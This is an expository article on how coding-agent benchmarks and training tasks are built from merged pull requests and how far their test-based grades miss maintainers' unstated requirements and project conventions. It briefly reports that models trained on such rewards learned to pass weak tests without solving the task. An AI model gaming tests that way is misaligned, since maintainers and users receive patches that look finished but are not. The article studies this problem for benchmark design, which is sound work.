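# Tacit intent in code contributions and whether coding rewards match what maintainers want

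## From a merged contribution to a training task

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files, run commands and try again when something fails. Training or testing such agents takes many tasks with results that a program can check, and researchers can make these from the past changes recorded in open-source projects. For a change that a project has already accepted, they can restore the earlier code, give the agent a task description and grade what it produces. The description usually leaves out some of what the project's maintainers require of the change, and this unstated part is called tacit intent. If the grade doesn't reflect tacit intent, or fails the agent for not guessing it, training on that grade may teach the agent to aim for something other than what the maintainers want. How serious this is depends first on how researchers turn an accepted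 change into a task.

### How a project takes in a change

A repository stores a project's files and their history. Each recorded state in that history is a commit, so anyone with a copy can go back to an earlier version of the code. On GitHub, which hosts most of the projects in question, developers also discuss the code through issues and pull requests. An issue is a ticket in which someone reports a bug, asks for a feature or describes other work to be done. A pull request is a proposed change, made up of the edited lines (the diff), a description and a comment thread. Automated checks then run the project's tests, small programs that call the code and compare the result with the expected one. In code review, other developers read the diff, ask questions and request changes. Finally, a maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes, either merges the pull request, which makes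 it part of the project, or rejects it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user noticed that a method of TfidfVectorizer, a tool that turns documents into word weights, accepts an argument called "copy" but ignores it. In the issue, the user pointed to two lines of code and asked whether they had missed something, but did not request a particular change. A developer could have made the argument work, deleted it, or replied that the behaviour was intended. Instead, the pull request that resolved the issue kept the argument and added a deprecation warning that it would be removed in version 0.24. The developers settled the wording of that warning in the pull request's discussion.

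### How SWE-bench makes the task

Most later work copies or reacts against the procedure that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) drawn from 12 popular Python projects. They collected 93,139 pull requests and kept one only if a maintainer had merged it, if its text or commit messages named an issue that it resolved ("fixes #24"), and if it edited at least one test file. That left 11,407 candidates.

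A script then splits each diff in two by file path. Edits to files with a word such as "test" or "testing" in their path become the test patch. All other edits become the merged patch, the human-written reference solution that papers also call the "gold" patch. In the scikit-learn case, the test patch adds a test that calls the method with the copy argument switched on and checks for a deprecation warning with a particular text, and the merged patch contains the code that issues the warning.

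Next, Jimenez and colleagues return the repository to its base commit, which the pull request was built on, and run the tests twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the merged patch added. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they represent the problem in the issue. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that existing behaviour still works. Jimenez and colleagues discard candidates that have no fail-to-pass tests, that will not install, or whose first run stops on a missing name. They exclude the last group because a test that calls a function by a name the merged patch invented would force the agent to guess that name. These filters left 2,294 tasks. The name filter does not catch the scikit-learn task, whose test uses only names that already existed but requires two sentences of English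 that are not in the issue.

The agent receives the codebase at the base commit and the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether this text includes early comments on the issue; OpenAI and *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) mention only the issue text. The agent does not see the pull request's description, the review thread or the hidden tests used to grade its patch. When the agent finishes, the grading program applies the test patch and the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs the test files that the pull request touched. The patch counts as correct if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Because the program runs only those test files, a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still count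 as correct.

An agent that followed the scikit-learn issue literally and made the copy argument work would fail. So would one that guessed the project's preference for a deprecation but phrased the warning differently. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for that reason. The same procedure can also produce a fair task. In an example from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the issue describes a function that crashes on one expression, and the hidden test checks that the function now returns the right result for exactly that expression, so an agent has little to guess.

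Fair tasks of this sort are common partly because, as Brand and Denain point out, filtering for merged pull requests with test changes heavily favours small, isolated bugs. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks. New features and redesigns, where a maintainer's preferences can matter more, are therefore rare.

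### The grade as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to repeat more of what it did in the attempts with high rewards. For a task in the SWE-bench format, the reward can be 1 if all the listed tests pass and 0 if any fails. Jimenez and colleagues trained their own models by an older method, having them imitate the human patches in about 19,000 pairs of issue and merged patch from 37 other projects. In reinforcement learning the model has no patch to copy, and any patch that passes the tests earns the reward. A benchmark's grader and a training reward can therefore be the same program, with the same faults. If the tests reject a good patch, the benchmark understates what the model can do, and training steers the model away from good patches of that kind. If they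 accept a bad one, the benchmark overstates the model's ability, and training encourages more bad patches like it. These errors are more dangerous in training, because the model learns from them, whereas in a benchmark they only shift a score. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that models trained with such rewards learned to pass weak tests without solving the task.

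### Three origins of the task description

SWE-bench takes its task descriptions from issues, which record what someone noticed before a solution existed. An issue describes the symptom, often includes a way to reproduce it, and sometimes proposes a remedy. Brand and Denain consider such proposals normal in bug reports, but they also found an issue that suggests a type of warning the merged patch did not use, so the text can steer the agent away from what the project chose. The description also leaves out what people decided after the issue was opened, including which remedy the project preferred, what reviewers asked the author to change, and how the warning should read. When professional developers examined 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. The flagging rule was designed to err on the high side, since one severe mark from any of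 three annotators was enough.

A second approach is to write the description after the solution exists. Deng and colleagues did this for 36 large pull requests to Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl, three open-source systems for training and running large language models. The changes average 1,818 lines across 17.4 files. They produce the description and tests together, because a correct patch can fail if a test enforces something the description doesn't mention.

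Building a task starts with the tests. An AI agent summarises what the pull request is meant to do and writes wrong patches that still pass all the project's own tests. It then writes additional tests, called "hidden probes", to catch them. For example, one verl change was supposed to send only the model weights that had changed. A wrong patch sent 65,536 entries when 655 had changed, and the probe counts the entries sent. The merged patch must pass each probe in three consecutive runs. The old code, every wrong patch and a hollow version in which all the new functions exist but raise an error must fail it. In 24 of the 36 pull requests, no original test checked a numerical result. Of the 15 meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 had no test for the saving. Six models made 216 submissions, of which 102 passed the original tests, and 33 of those failed the probes.

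Next, a program lists every name that the merged patch introduces and the tests refer to. A second AI agent writes the task description from that list, the pull request's own description, the merged patch, the tests and a record of the behaviours the probes check. Its template covers what the change does and why, the data flow before and after, the files involved, the behaviour the code must support, and the names and call formats the tests rely on. It leaves out how to implement the change, including algorithms, formulas, numerical constants and tolerances. An automatic check rejects a draft that omits a required name, and another AI agent rejects one that gives away part of the solution.

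Such a text tells the agent much that an issue would not, including where in the code the change belongs. Under this template, the text for the scikit-learn change would have to spell out the deprecation and give the exact wording of the warning, because the test matches that wording. The inputs do not include the review discussion, so a reviewer's wish reaches the agent only if it appears in the pull request's description, the merged patch or the tests, and the writer of the text read it as a requirement. The line between "what" and "how" is also hard to draw. An agent can derive a constant that follows from the mathematics but not one that the developers simply chose, yet the template treats both as "how".

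Deng and colleagues also tested two models, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the 19 Megatron-LM tasks with the pull requests' original descriptions in place of the rewritten ones. They report that neither model resolved any task, compared with 52.6% and 42.1% respectively with the rewritten descriptions. Much of the gap probably arises because the original descriptions omit names that the tests call, which the agents had no way to know. The result is strong evidence that a pull request's description and tests do not make a usable task on their own, but weak evidence about maintainers' subtler wishes. The only correct patch that each probe must accept is the merged one, so a probe could also reject a sound alternative, and the procedure would not detect this.

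The third source of tasks does not use merged pull requests. By 2026, OpenAI's audits had found faulty tests or descriptions in both SWE-bench Verified and a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In response, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced 100 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch for codebases they know. The engineers belong to the network of Toptal, the company that produced the benchmark. Each wrote a ticket against a recent commit, solved it and built a grader for it. The rules forbid tasks based on bugs already fixed in public. The ticket should read as if a senior engineer were assigning the work, "saying what is wanted and never how to do it".

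The median ticket has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. In SWE-bench, the median description is about as long, at 140 words, but the median merged patch changes only about 15 lines. Much of what the expert wants must therefore come from somewhere other than the ticket. The authoring rules allow difficulty that comes from unwritten repository conventions, provided an agent could discover them. They rule out tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the repository, or that accept only one implementation without any hint of it in the ticket. Each ticket contains one engineer's request, and its omissions are meant to be recoverable. The process doesn't include other people's objections or the compromises that come out of a review.

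The grader follows the same idea. It scores a patch on a list of criteria, a median of ten per task, each with a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ, where the weights sum to 1. The patch's overall score is the weighted sum Σwᵢcᵢ, with two exceptions. If the patch fails a criterion marked as a "blocker", its score cannot exceed a cap (0.60, for instance). If it fails a "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests alone, its score is 0. For 35 of the tasks, the author also supplied a different valid solution that the grader had to accept. InfraDev's probes lack this safeguard. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but only about a quarter of their runs earned full credit. Across all seven models, blockers and gates lowered the score of roughly one run in ten. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks for their difficulty to current models, so the scores do not measure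 how well agents handle ordinary requests.

They describe the blockers and gates as what a maintainer would refuse to merge. An engineer who knows a project well is a reasonable judge of that, but 98 of the 100 tasks are new changes to public projects, and no maintainer of those projects has accepted the reference solutions. A merged pull request at least shows that someone with authority accepted one version of the change.

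The scikit-learn fix is public and so could not become a task of this kind. In a ticket of the same style, the author might ask the agent to deprecate the unused argument without specifying the warning's wording. Under the rules, the grader could then require a warning but not particular sentences. The author could also leave out how many versions ahead to announce the removal, provided that earlier deprecations in the code show what the project usually does.

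## What tacit intent is and where it is kept

The tacit intent of a change consists of the requirements that the task description does not state but whose violation would lead maintainers to refuse a patch or send it back. In the scikit-learn example, warning users was part of the tacit intent. The issue does not ask for a warning, but the maintainers would probably have sent back a patch that simply deleted the unused argument, because code that passes it would suddenly stop working.

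Whether a requirement is tacit depends on the text the agent receives. If someone rewrites the description to ask for a deprecation, the maintainers still want the same things, but that part of their intent is no longer tacit. Tests are not part of the definition, because a hidden test may check a tacit requirement, omit it, or enforce a detail that no maintainer cares about. A merge is only partial evidence of tacit intent, because the definition depends on which other versions of the change the maintainers would have rejected.

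### In the repository, in other records, in people's heads

An agent can infer some tacit requirements from the repository. *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development* (Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, 2015) quotes a maintainer who wants contributions to match the spirit of the project's other interfaces and the programming style of its existing code. An issue is unlikely to spell out these preferences, but the existing functions illustrate them.

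Other requirements are in written records outside the code, such as issue threads, review comments, mailing lists and chat. The scikit-learn developers' decision to deprecate the argument is in the pull request, which the agent doesn't see. GitHub stores issue and pull request discussions separately from the project's files, so a copy of the repository doesn't include them. It does include commit messages, which are part of the repository's history.

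The rest exists only in people's heads. In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) traced a Microsoft bug report that a team had closed as "By Design", meaning the software was behaving as intended. The team was then meeting daily to review bug reports and discussed most of them for a minute or less. The record had no link to a specification, and the researchers needed interviews to learn why the team had decided against a fix. A programmer working from the record alone might well have tried to fix the behaviour and had the patch refused.

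Requirements also move between these places. When a reviewer explains an objection, a requirement that was only in the reviewer's head enters the written record. Once the author revises the patch and a maintainer merges it, later contributors can find an example in the code. But an agent attempting the original task works on the code as it was before any of this happened.

### Knowledge that people don't or can't write down

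The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished two kinds of knowledge that this phrase can cover. The first is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, perhaps because they take it for granted or don't realise that the listener lacks it. The second is hard to put into words at all, and includes bodily skills such as riding a bicycle and the sense of what is appropriate that people acquire by living in a community.

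Some of the tacit intent in a software project would be easy to write down. A maintainer could state in one sentence how many versions ahead to announce a removal, and a longer task description could include it. It is much harder to specify in advance whether a new feature suits the program's design.

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a case of the harder sort. One group of programmers wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Another group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. They received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from the original group. Even so, several of their major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. The additions they proposed instead would have destroyed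 the power and simplicity of the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. About ten years later, after other programmers had modified the compiler without the original group's guidance, the original structure was still visible but no longer did any good.

Naur concludes that the original group had a "theory" of the program, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program can give a reason for each part of it and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur argues that no set of rules can capture this sense of resemblance. He also observes that programmers can usually make a requested change in many ways that all produce the right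 behaviour, but only some of these fit the theory. A maintainer who has the theory would therefore send back some changes that pass behavioural tests.

Naur also claims that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. Miller, in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who believed that better documentation could convey everything needed to maintain and modify a program. Miller replies with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Someone could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle, and likewise no text can amount to the ability to change a program well.

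The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular requirement is impossible to write down. In the compiler case, the original programmers could say what was wrong with each proposal as soon as they saw it. They had not produced a document that would lead others to the same verdicts unaided, but their documentation did discuss the relevant facilities, so the readers may share the blame. Naur's evidence is also limited to a handful of cases from his own experience or that of people he knew. His advice that new programmers work closely with those who already have the theory does not depend on the stronger claim that some requirements are impossible to write down. An agent that receives only an issue and the code has no opportunity to work this way.

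Miller adds that only a human can have a theory, but this doesn't follow from Ryle's account. If having a theory means being able to apply, explain and adapt it, an agent that could do those things would have one. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents can do them in an unfamiliar project.

Even requirements that would be easy to write down often go unwritten, and for good reasons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward given to an AI system with a contract between people. A complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long held that nobody can write one in practice, and the paper collects their reasons. People fail to foresee every circumstance, or decide that thinking through and drafting more terms isn't worth the effort. Some conditions are too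 hard to describe clearly or to verify. The parties also leave some questions open on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

All of these apply to an issue on GitHub. The person reporting a bug can't list every way a fix might break something else, and has no reason to repeat the project's style rules. "Elegant code" is a real requirement in many projects but is hard to define. Code review resembles planned renegotiation because the parties settle details once there is a patch to discuss.

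Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety to explain how people cope with such gaps. A robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room, and there is a vase in its path. If the reward covers only boxes, the robot will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The person knows that law and community norms add implied terms to the agreement, and that breaking the vase could lead to a charge, a bad reputation or embarrassment. Both parties can rely on these terms without discussing them. The terms also have limits, because nobody would expect the worker to finish the job after the employer had locked the door.

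On this view, a task description is an incomplete contract, and a project's conventions supply many of its implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need to draw on norms from outside the contract. They do not recommend programming a fixed set of norms into the AI, since the right action varies with the setting. If a robot is carrying boxes of urgently needed medical equipment, knocking over a vase in its path may not matter. Similarly, a patch that one project would welcome may break another's rules.

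The comparison is weaker for enforcement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect a neutral process to fill the gaps in a contract, and both parties can roughly predict its decisions. In an open-source project, the maintainer both wants the work done and judges whether it is acceptable. A contributor usually can't appeal to a neutral party, so a maintainer's unusual demand can be as binding as a widely shared convention.

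### How much do the records leave out?

Aranda and Venolia's study provides the most direct evidence of what written records lack. They chose ten recently closed bugs from three Microsoft product divisions, nine at random and one that had come through customer support. For each bug, they gathered the bug record, emails, meeting requests, specifications and other electronic traces, then worked backwards through the people involved. They interviewed 26 people in all. They also sent 1,500 employees a survey about the last bug each had helped resolve, and 110 responded.

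The bug record was wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all of them. Even the full set of electronic traces left out important details in nine. Aranda and Venolia counted the events they could reconstruct at four levels of effort. The totals across the ten bugs were 103 events from automated analysis of the bug records alone, 315 after adding an automated search of emails and other repositories, 519 after careful reading by a person, and 617 after interviews.

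These counts show that the written records were more complete than the headline finding suggests. Someone who read all of them could recover 84% of the events, and two complicated bugs account for 93 of the 98 events that only interviews revealed. In four cases the interviews added no events. The interviews did supply reasons, such as why a team refused a fix or why a tester reported a bug that she suspected was a false alarm, and Aranda and Venolia found that these answers often explained the rest of the history. An outsider would also need such reasons to predict which patch a team would refuse. Much of what a careful reader could find was in internal email, which an agent working from a repository cannot access.

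The survey results are consistent with this, although only 7.3% of those invited answered. Respondents judged that the root cause was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 26% of bug records, and that the account of what people had done to fix the bug had the same problems in 35%. Of the records where the fix had changed code, 23% had no link to the change.

Everyone in the study worked at Microsoft, and the researchers looked only at bug fixes. They excluded a trial case involving a new feature because it was so different. They acknowledge that open-source projects may lose less information, because their developers communicate mostly in writing. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), a post on the software research review site It Will Never Work in Theory, describes a later study of thousands of bug reports from several projects as, from one perspective, a large-scale replication. That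 study examined mislabelled reports, such as feature requests filed as bugs. It supports the finding that records contain errors, but does not test what people know and never write down.

Gousios and colleagues surveyed open source maintainers about what they look for in pull requests. They selected 3,400 GitHub projects that had received at least one pull request in every week of 2013, and wrote to one of the people who merged the most pull requests in each. After a pilot, they collected 749 answers. When asked to choose from a list the three main reasons for rejecting a pull request, respondents most often picked poor technical quality (85%), failing tests (55%) and failure to follow project conventions (48%). Other researchers have measured how often patches break such conventions.

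An open question about what decides whether a contribution is accepted drew 324 answers. Quality came first, and many respondents also mentioned fit with the project's goals and technical design. A contributor can often infer the design from the code, but the goals may exist only in the maintainers' plans. Some respondents said that preserving their own vision of the project was one of their main difficulties. Another common difficulty was explaining a rejection without hurting the contributor's feelings, so even a written reason for refusing a patch may be softened.

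Maintainers reported what they believe they do, and their behaviour may differ. Respondents considered tests important, but an earlier analysis of pull request data by some of the same researchers found that including them made little difference to acceptance. Gousios and colleagues suspect that the conflict comes from how the earlier work measured tests. About 35% of the responses also came from people who had heard of the survey from others, and the sampled projects are busy ones, which may face more pressure to turn contributions away.

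Pull requests may contain less of the discussion than one would expect. Wilson (2016), in *Pull-Based Development*, reproduces the abstract of a companion survey in which 645 leading contributors to open-source projects reported that communication inside pull requests is limited to low-level concerns. If so, even the whole review thread would give an agent more information about details of the code than about the project's direction.

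For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers, categorized 570 comments from 200 review threads, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% asked for improvements unrelated to correctness, such as following better coding practices, removing unused code or making code easier to read. Most of the interviewed programmers also said that at least one reviewer checks a change against the team's conventions for things like formatting and naming.

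The 29% shows that reviewers spend much of their effort on qualities that tests rarely check, but it does not measure tacit intent. A reviewer can suggest a clearer variable name and still approve the patch if the author ignores the suggestion, and Bacchelli and Bird did not record which comments were conditions for approval.

The study also gives some idea of how much discussion goes unrecorded. Reviewers said that their main difficulty was understanding a change and the reason for it, and that 20% to 40% of the time they asked the author in person. Of the programmers surveyed, 82% said that reviewers who know the changed files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle problems. A patch may therefore be held to a higher standard when an expert happens to review it.

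Recent evidence is thinner. *Locating Community Smells in Software Development Processes Using Higher-Order Network Centralities* (2023) includes interviews with one product team whose records go back 20 years. All the interviewees agreed that merging changes requires deep knowledge of the product's structure and history, which is slow and difficult to gain. Only experienced members merge changes, and three or four people have held that role at any time. This fits Naur's account, although one team can't show how common the pattern is. None of these studies counts requirements, so they don't show what share of tacit intent is in the code, in other records or in people's memories.

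### What does not count as tacit intent

A tacit requirement differs from ambiguous wording, which readers can take in more than one way, because the description doesn't mention it at all. Ambiguity does no harm if the maintainers would accept a patch based on either reading. But if they would accept only one, whatever an insider uses to identify the right reading is part of tacit intent.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* applies a similar distinction to SWE-Bench Pro. The auditors gave AI agents access to each suspect task's repository so they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code and conventions resolve from descriptions that lack necessary information. Experienced engineers reviewed the same tasks in parallel. Their judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, so informed reviewers can disagree about what is wrong with a task.

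One task in the audit belongs to neither group. Its description asked for a line of text with one leading space, but the hidden tests required two. The description was wrong, so an agent that followed it exactly would fail. An agent can reasonably use conventions to fill a gap, but it should not have to disregard an explicit instruction. OpenAI says such mismatches arise because people wrote these issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over long exchanges, and not as self-contained tasks.

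Tacit intent can be harder to separate from one reviewer's taste. Some developers told Bacchelli and Bird that colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy, and miss real errors. A formatting comment becomes a requirement only if maintainers won't merge the patch without the change. One sign that the comment reflects more than taste is that another maintainer of the same project would insist on the change too. If the project has only one maintainer, one can ask whether they would demand the same change from another contributor next month. If they would, it works as a convention, even if it began as a personal preference.

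The merged patch also contains choices, such as the names of new functions, the order of the code and the wording of messages, where the maintainers might have been equally happy with alternatives. In the scikit-learn case, they wanted users to receive a clear warning that the argument would disappear. They are very unlikely to have rejected a patch just for wording an equally clear warning differently. But the hidden test requires the merged patch's exact wording, which was incidental to what they wanted.

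### Hard cases for the definition

Maintainers of the same project may disagree about whether to accept a patch. Gousios and colleagues found that controversial contributions can need long discussions before the core team agrees. What counts as tacit intent then depends on how the project makes decisions. At least 20 respondents said that more than one developer must review a pull request, and where two people have to approve it, a demand from either can block it. Where any maintainer can merge alone, the result may depend on who does the review, and 42% of the respondents pass a review to someone else when they don't know the code. If one maintainer would merge a patch and another would refuse it, the project has no settled position, and it would be arbitrary to call either view the maintainers' intent. A requirement should count as tacit intent only if the project's normal procedure would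 lead to the refusal of a patch that doesn't meet it, whichever maintainer handled the patch.

A maintainer may also recognise a requirement only after seeing a patch that breaks it. The definition covers this case because it depends on what maintainers would refuse, whether or not they had thought of it beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas. The buyer may never have thought about rotten peas, but would certainly refuse to pay for them. The programmers who wrote Naur's compiler were in a similar position when they saw the other group's proposals. Researchers who ask maintainers to list their requirements in advance will therefore miss some of them. Showing maintainers several different patches and asking which they would accept should reveal more, although it takes more of their time.

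The most difficult case is a requirement that somebody invents during review. A reviewer might read a finished patch and realise that the new option should also work from the command line, which nobody had thought of when the issue was opened. The reviewer may then hold up the patch until the author adds it. Taken literally, the definition would count this requirement as part of the original task's tacit intent, but even someone who knew everything the maintainers thought when they wrote the issue could not have foreseen it.

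A requirement is therefore part of a task's tacit intent if the maintainers would have refused a patch for violating it, judging by the standards and aims they had when the issue was written. This includes objections they had not yet put into words, such as those of the compiler programmers, who already had a view of the design, but excludes wishes they formed later.

It can be hard to tell whether a reviewer's request reflects an old standard or a new idea, because reviewers rarely say which. The merged patch and its tests combine changes of both kinds. The review thread sometimes shows when a requirement first came up. Otherwise, a researcher would have to ask the people involved.

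## Project conventions the description does not mention

Project conventions mostly avoid this timing problem because they existed before anyone opened the issue. They are also the part of tacit intent that an agent is most likely to find, since the repository either states them or contains examples of them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a tool that collects a project's conventions, and RepoNormBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents follow them.

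One paper calls a convention a "repository norm" and writes it as n = (r, s, c, e). The rule r is what a contributor should do, the scope s is the set of files it governs, the condition c is when the rule applies, and e is any exception. Suppose a guide says to use pytest, a Python testing tool, for new tests. The rule is to use pytest, the scope is the tests folder, the condition is that the contributor is adding a test, and there is no exception. An agent that picked up only the rule might also convert all the old tests, which nobody wanted.

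Maintainers write some conventions down in contribution guides, configuration files and the scripts that run automated checks. Others are visible only in how existing code works. He et al. label each convention as required, recommended or observed in the code. Some of the recommended and observed conventions may not be part of tacit intent, because maintainers might merge a patch that breaks them.

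### Two patches that passed their tests

Jinja is a Python library for filling in templates, such as those for web pages. Its contribution guide requires every code change to come with tests, updated documentation and an entry in the changelog, a file listing what is new in each release. One task in the benchmark asked for a case-sensitivity option on a function that sorts items into groups. The model Qwen 3.5 Flash added the option, wrote tests for it and updated the function's documentation, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But the model did not add a changelog entry. The task description had not mentioned one, though the changelog already had an "Unreleased" heading for it.

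The other case comes from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the tokens that language models process. Its encoder, written in Rust, cannot accept surrogates, which are codes that normally come in pairs to represent one character but sometimes appear alone in damaged text. Tiktoken's existing function catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment in the code explains why. The task was to add an option for encoding text in overlapping chunks. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept the repair for ordinary encoding, as the description required, but its new chunking code called the Rust encoder without the repair. The patch passed all 18 functional checks, none of which tested the chunking code with a surrogate.

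An agent could have found the Jinja requirement by reading one file. For Tiktoken, it had to infer from a single function and its comment that any new route to the encoder needs the same protection. The description may have misled the agent, which could have read the request to keep the repair on the ordinary path as meaning that the other path doesn't need one. The Tiktoken omission is probably more serious, because users could hit an error that the library already has code to avoid, whereas a maintainer could add Jinja's missing changelog line while merging.

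### How often agents break conventions

RepoNormBench has 121 tasks from six Python projects, adapted from an earlier benchmark called CooperBench. With help from AI models, He and colleagues searched the projects' documentation, configuration, code and tests, and listed 160 conventions relevant to the tasks. One convention can apply to several tasks, which gives 1,024 task–convention pairs, an average of about 8.5 per task. The task description does not explicitly state the convention in 670 of these pairs.

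Automated checks then decide whether a patch follows each convention that applies to it. If a patch for task i passes Pᵢ of these checks and fails Fᵢ, its score is Pᵢ/(Pᵢ + Fᵢ). The norm compliance rate is the average of these scores:

NCR = (1/|T|) Σ Pᵢ/(Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

The sum runs over T, the set of tasks with at least one convention that the checks could decide. A patch that follows six of eight conventions scores 75%, and every task counts equally, however many conventions apply to it.

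He and colleagues report the rate separately for two groups. Contribution conventions cover the work that accompanies a change, including tests, documentation, changelog entries, code style and type annotations. Behavioural conventions cover what the program does, how other code can call it, and which other software it depends on. The table gives both rates, the share of tasks where the patch passed every functional test, and the share where it also met every applicable convention ("joint success").

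| Model | Guidance | Contribution | Behavioural | Functional success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | none | 33.8% | 96.5% | 59.5% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | RepoNorm | 49.2% | 96.0% | 68.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | none | 32.2% | 94.8% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | RepoNorm | 43.4% | 93.8% | 52.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | none | 25.3% | 87.6% | 30.6% | 0.8% |
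| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | RepoNorm | 33.3% | 90.3% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Without guidance, DeepSeek passed all the functional tests on 72 tasks but met every convention on only four of them. A reward based on the functional tests would have given full marks to the other 68 patches too. Most of the convention violations that such a reward would miss resemble the Jinja case. The models nearly always followed behavioural conventions, which overlap with what functional tests check, so the Tiktoken omission is unusual.

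The drop from 72 to four does not mean maintainers would have refused 68 patches. Each task has eight or nine conventions, and a patch fails if it breaks any one of them, but maintainers might overlook some lapses or fix them themselves. He and colleagues, not the projects' maintainers, drew up the list of conventions. The three models are also lighter versions of their makers' systems, so stronger agents may do better, and each model attempted each task only once per condition.

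He and colleagues also edited all 121 task descriptions, partly to remove implementation guidance. If the deleted text had reminded agents of conventions, RepoNorm would partly have been restoring information that the edits removed. To check this, they compared the old and new descriptions for the 670 pairs. In 651, the original had not mentioned the convention either. The edits had removed a partial reminder in 16, and the remaining three were unclear. RepoNorm's advantage persisted on the 651 pairs, so the edits do not explain it. The comparison covers only compliance, not how the edits or the extensive changes to the functional tests affected functional success.

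The compliance checks appear sound except on documentation. He et al. tried them on 455 patches written for the purpose. The checks passed every patch that should have passed and caught 302 of 341 deliberate violations. All 39 misses involved misleading documentation, because the checks test whether the documentation changed but not whether it is correct. The true rate of compliance may therefore be somewhat lower than the reported one.

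RepoNorm's guidance raised compliance with contribution conventions by 8 to 15 percentage points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. The differences for behavioural conventions were small and could be due to chance. Functional success rose by 5.8 to 9.1 points and joint success by 0.8 to 5.0 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant once He and colleagues corrected for 12 comparisons. DeepSeek's rise in joint success from four tasks to ten came closest, with a p-value of 0.031 before the correction and 0.375 after it.

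### Inferring an unwritten rule

RepoNorm uses a language model to extract each written convention from the project's documents, then checks that the quoted text supports the rule, its scope and its condition. Unwritten conventions take more work. He et al. illustrate the procedure with Jinja's filters, which are functions that a template applies to a value. Some filters return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list.

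RepoNorm first indexes the code, and a language model notes what individual functions do. From the filters named "first" and "random", it hypothesizes that every filter that turns a sequence into a single value returns "undefined" for an empty sequence. RepoNorm then lists all the functions in the relevant file and labels each one it inspects as a supporting case, a counterexample, irrelevant or unclear. Five filters support the hypothesis, but "sum" returns its starting value, normally zero, and "join" returns an empty string.

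These counterexamples show the hypothesis is too broad. RepoNorm may narrow it once at this stage and check it again. The revised rule covers only filters that select one of the items they receive, which excludes "sum" and "join". RepoNorm also checks whether the cases are independent. "min" and "max" share a helper function, so their agreement counts as one piece of evidence.

A final stage decides whether to accept the rule, reject it or leave it for review. If a question remains, RepoNorm can search the project's history. In this case, Jinja's developers had moved a second version of the "first" filter into the same file and kept its behaviour for empty input. Such history can support a rule, but RepoNorm doesn't accept one without evidence in the current code.

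GPT-6 Astra judged 86% of a sample of 300 accepted conventions to be correct in every detail. Two human reviewers rechecked 140 entries from this sample and a second one. They agreed with each other on 126 entries, and the model agreed with them on 114 of those 126. But the accepted conventions fully covered only 35 of the 160 conventions in the benchmark, and partly covered another 28. When an AI reviewer was allowed to accept more candidates, full coverage rose to 84 and the share judged correct fell to 75%. These errors matter less in guidance, which an agent can ignore, than they would in a reward. If a grader used the accepted conventions as criteria, about one in seven would be wrong in some detail, and some of those would cause it to reject acceptable contributions.

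### When existing code shows a preference

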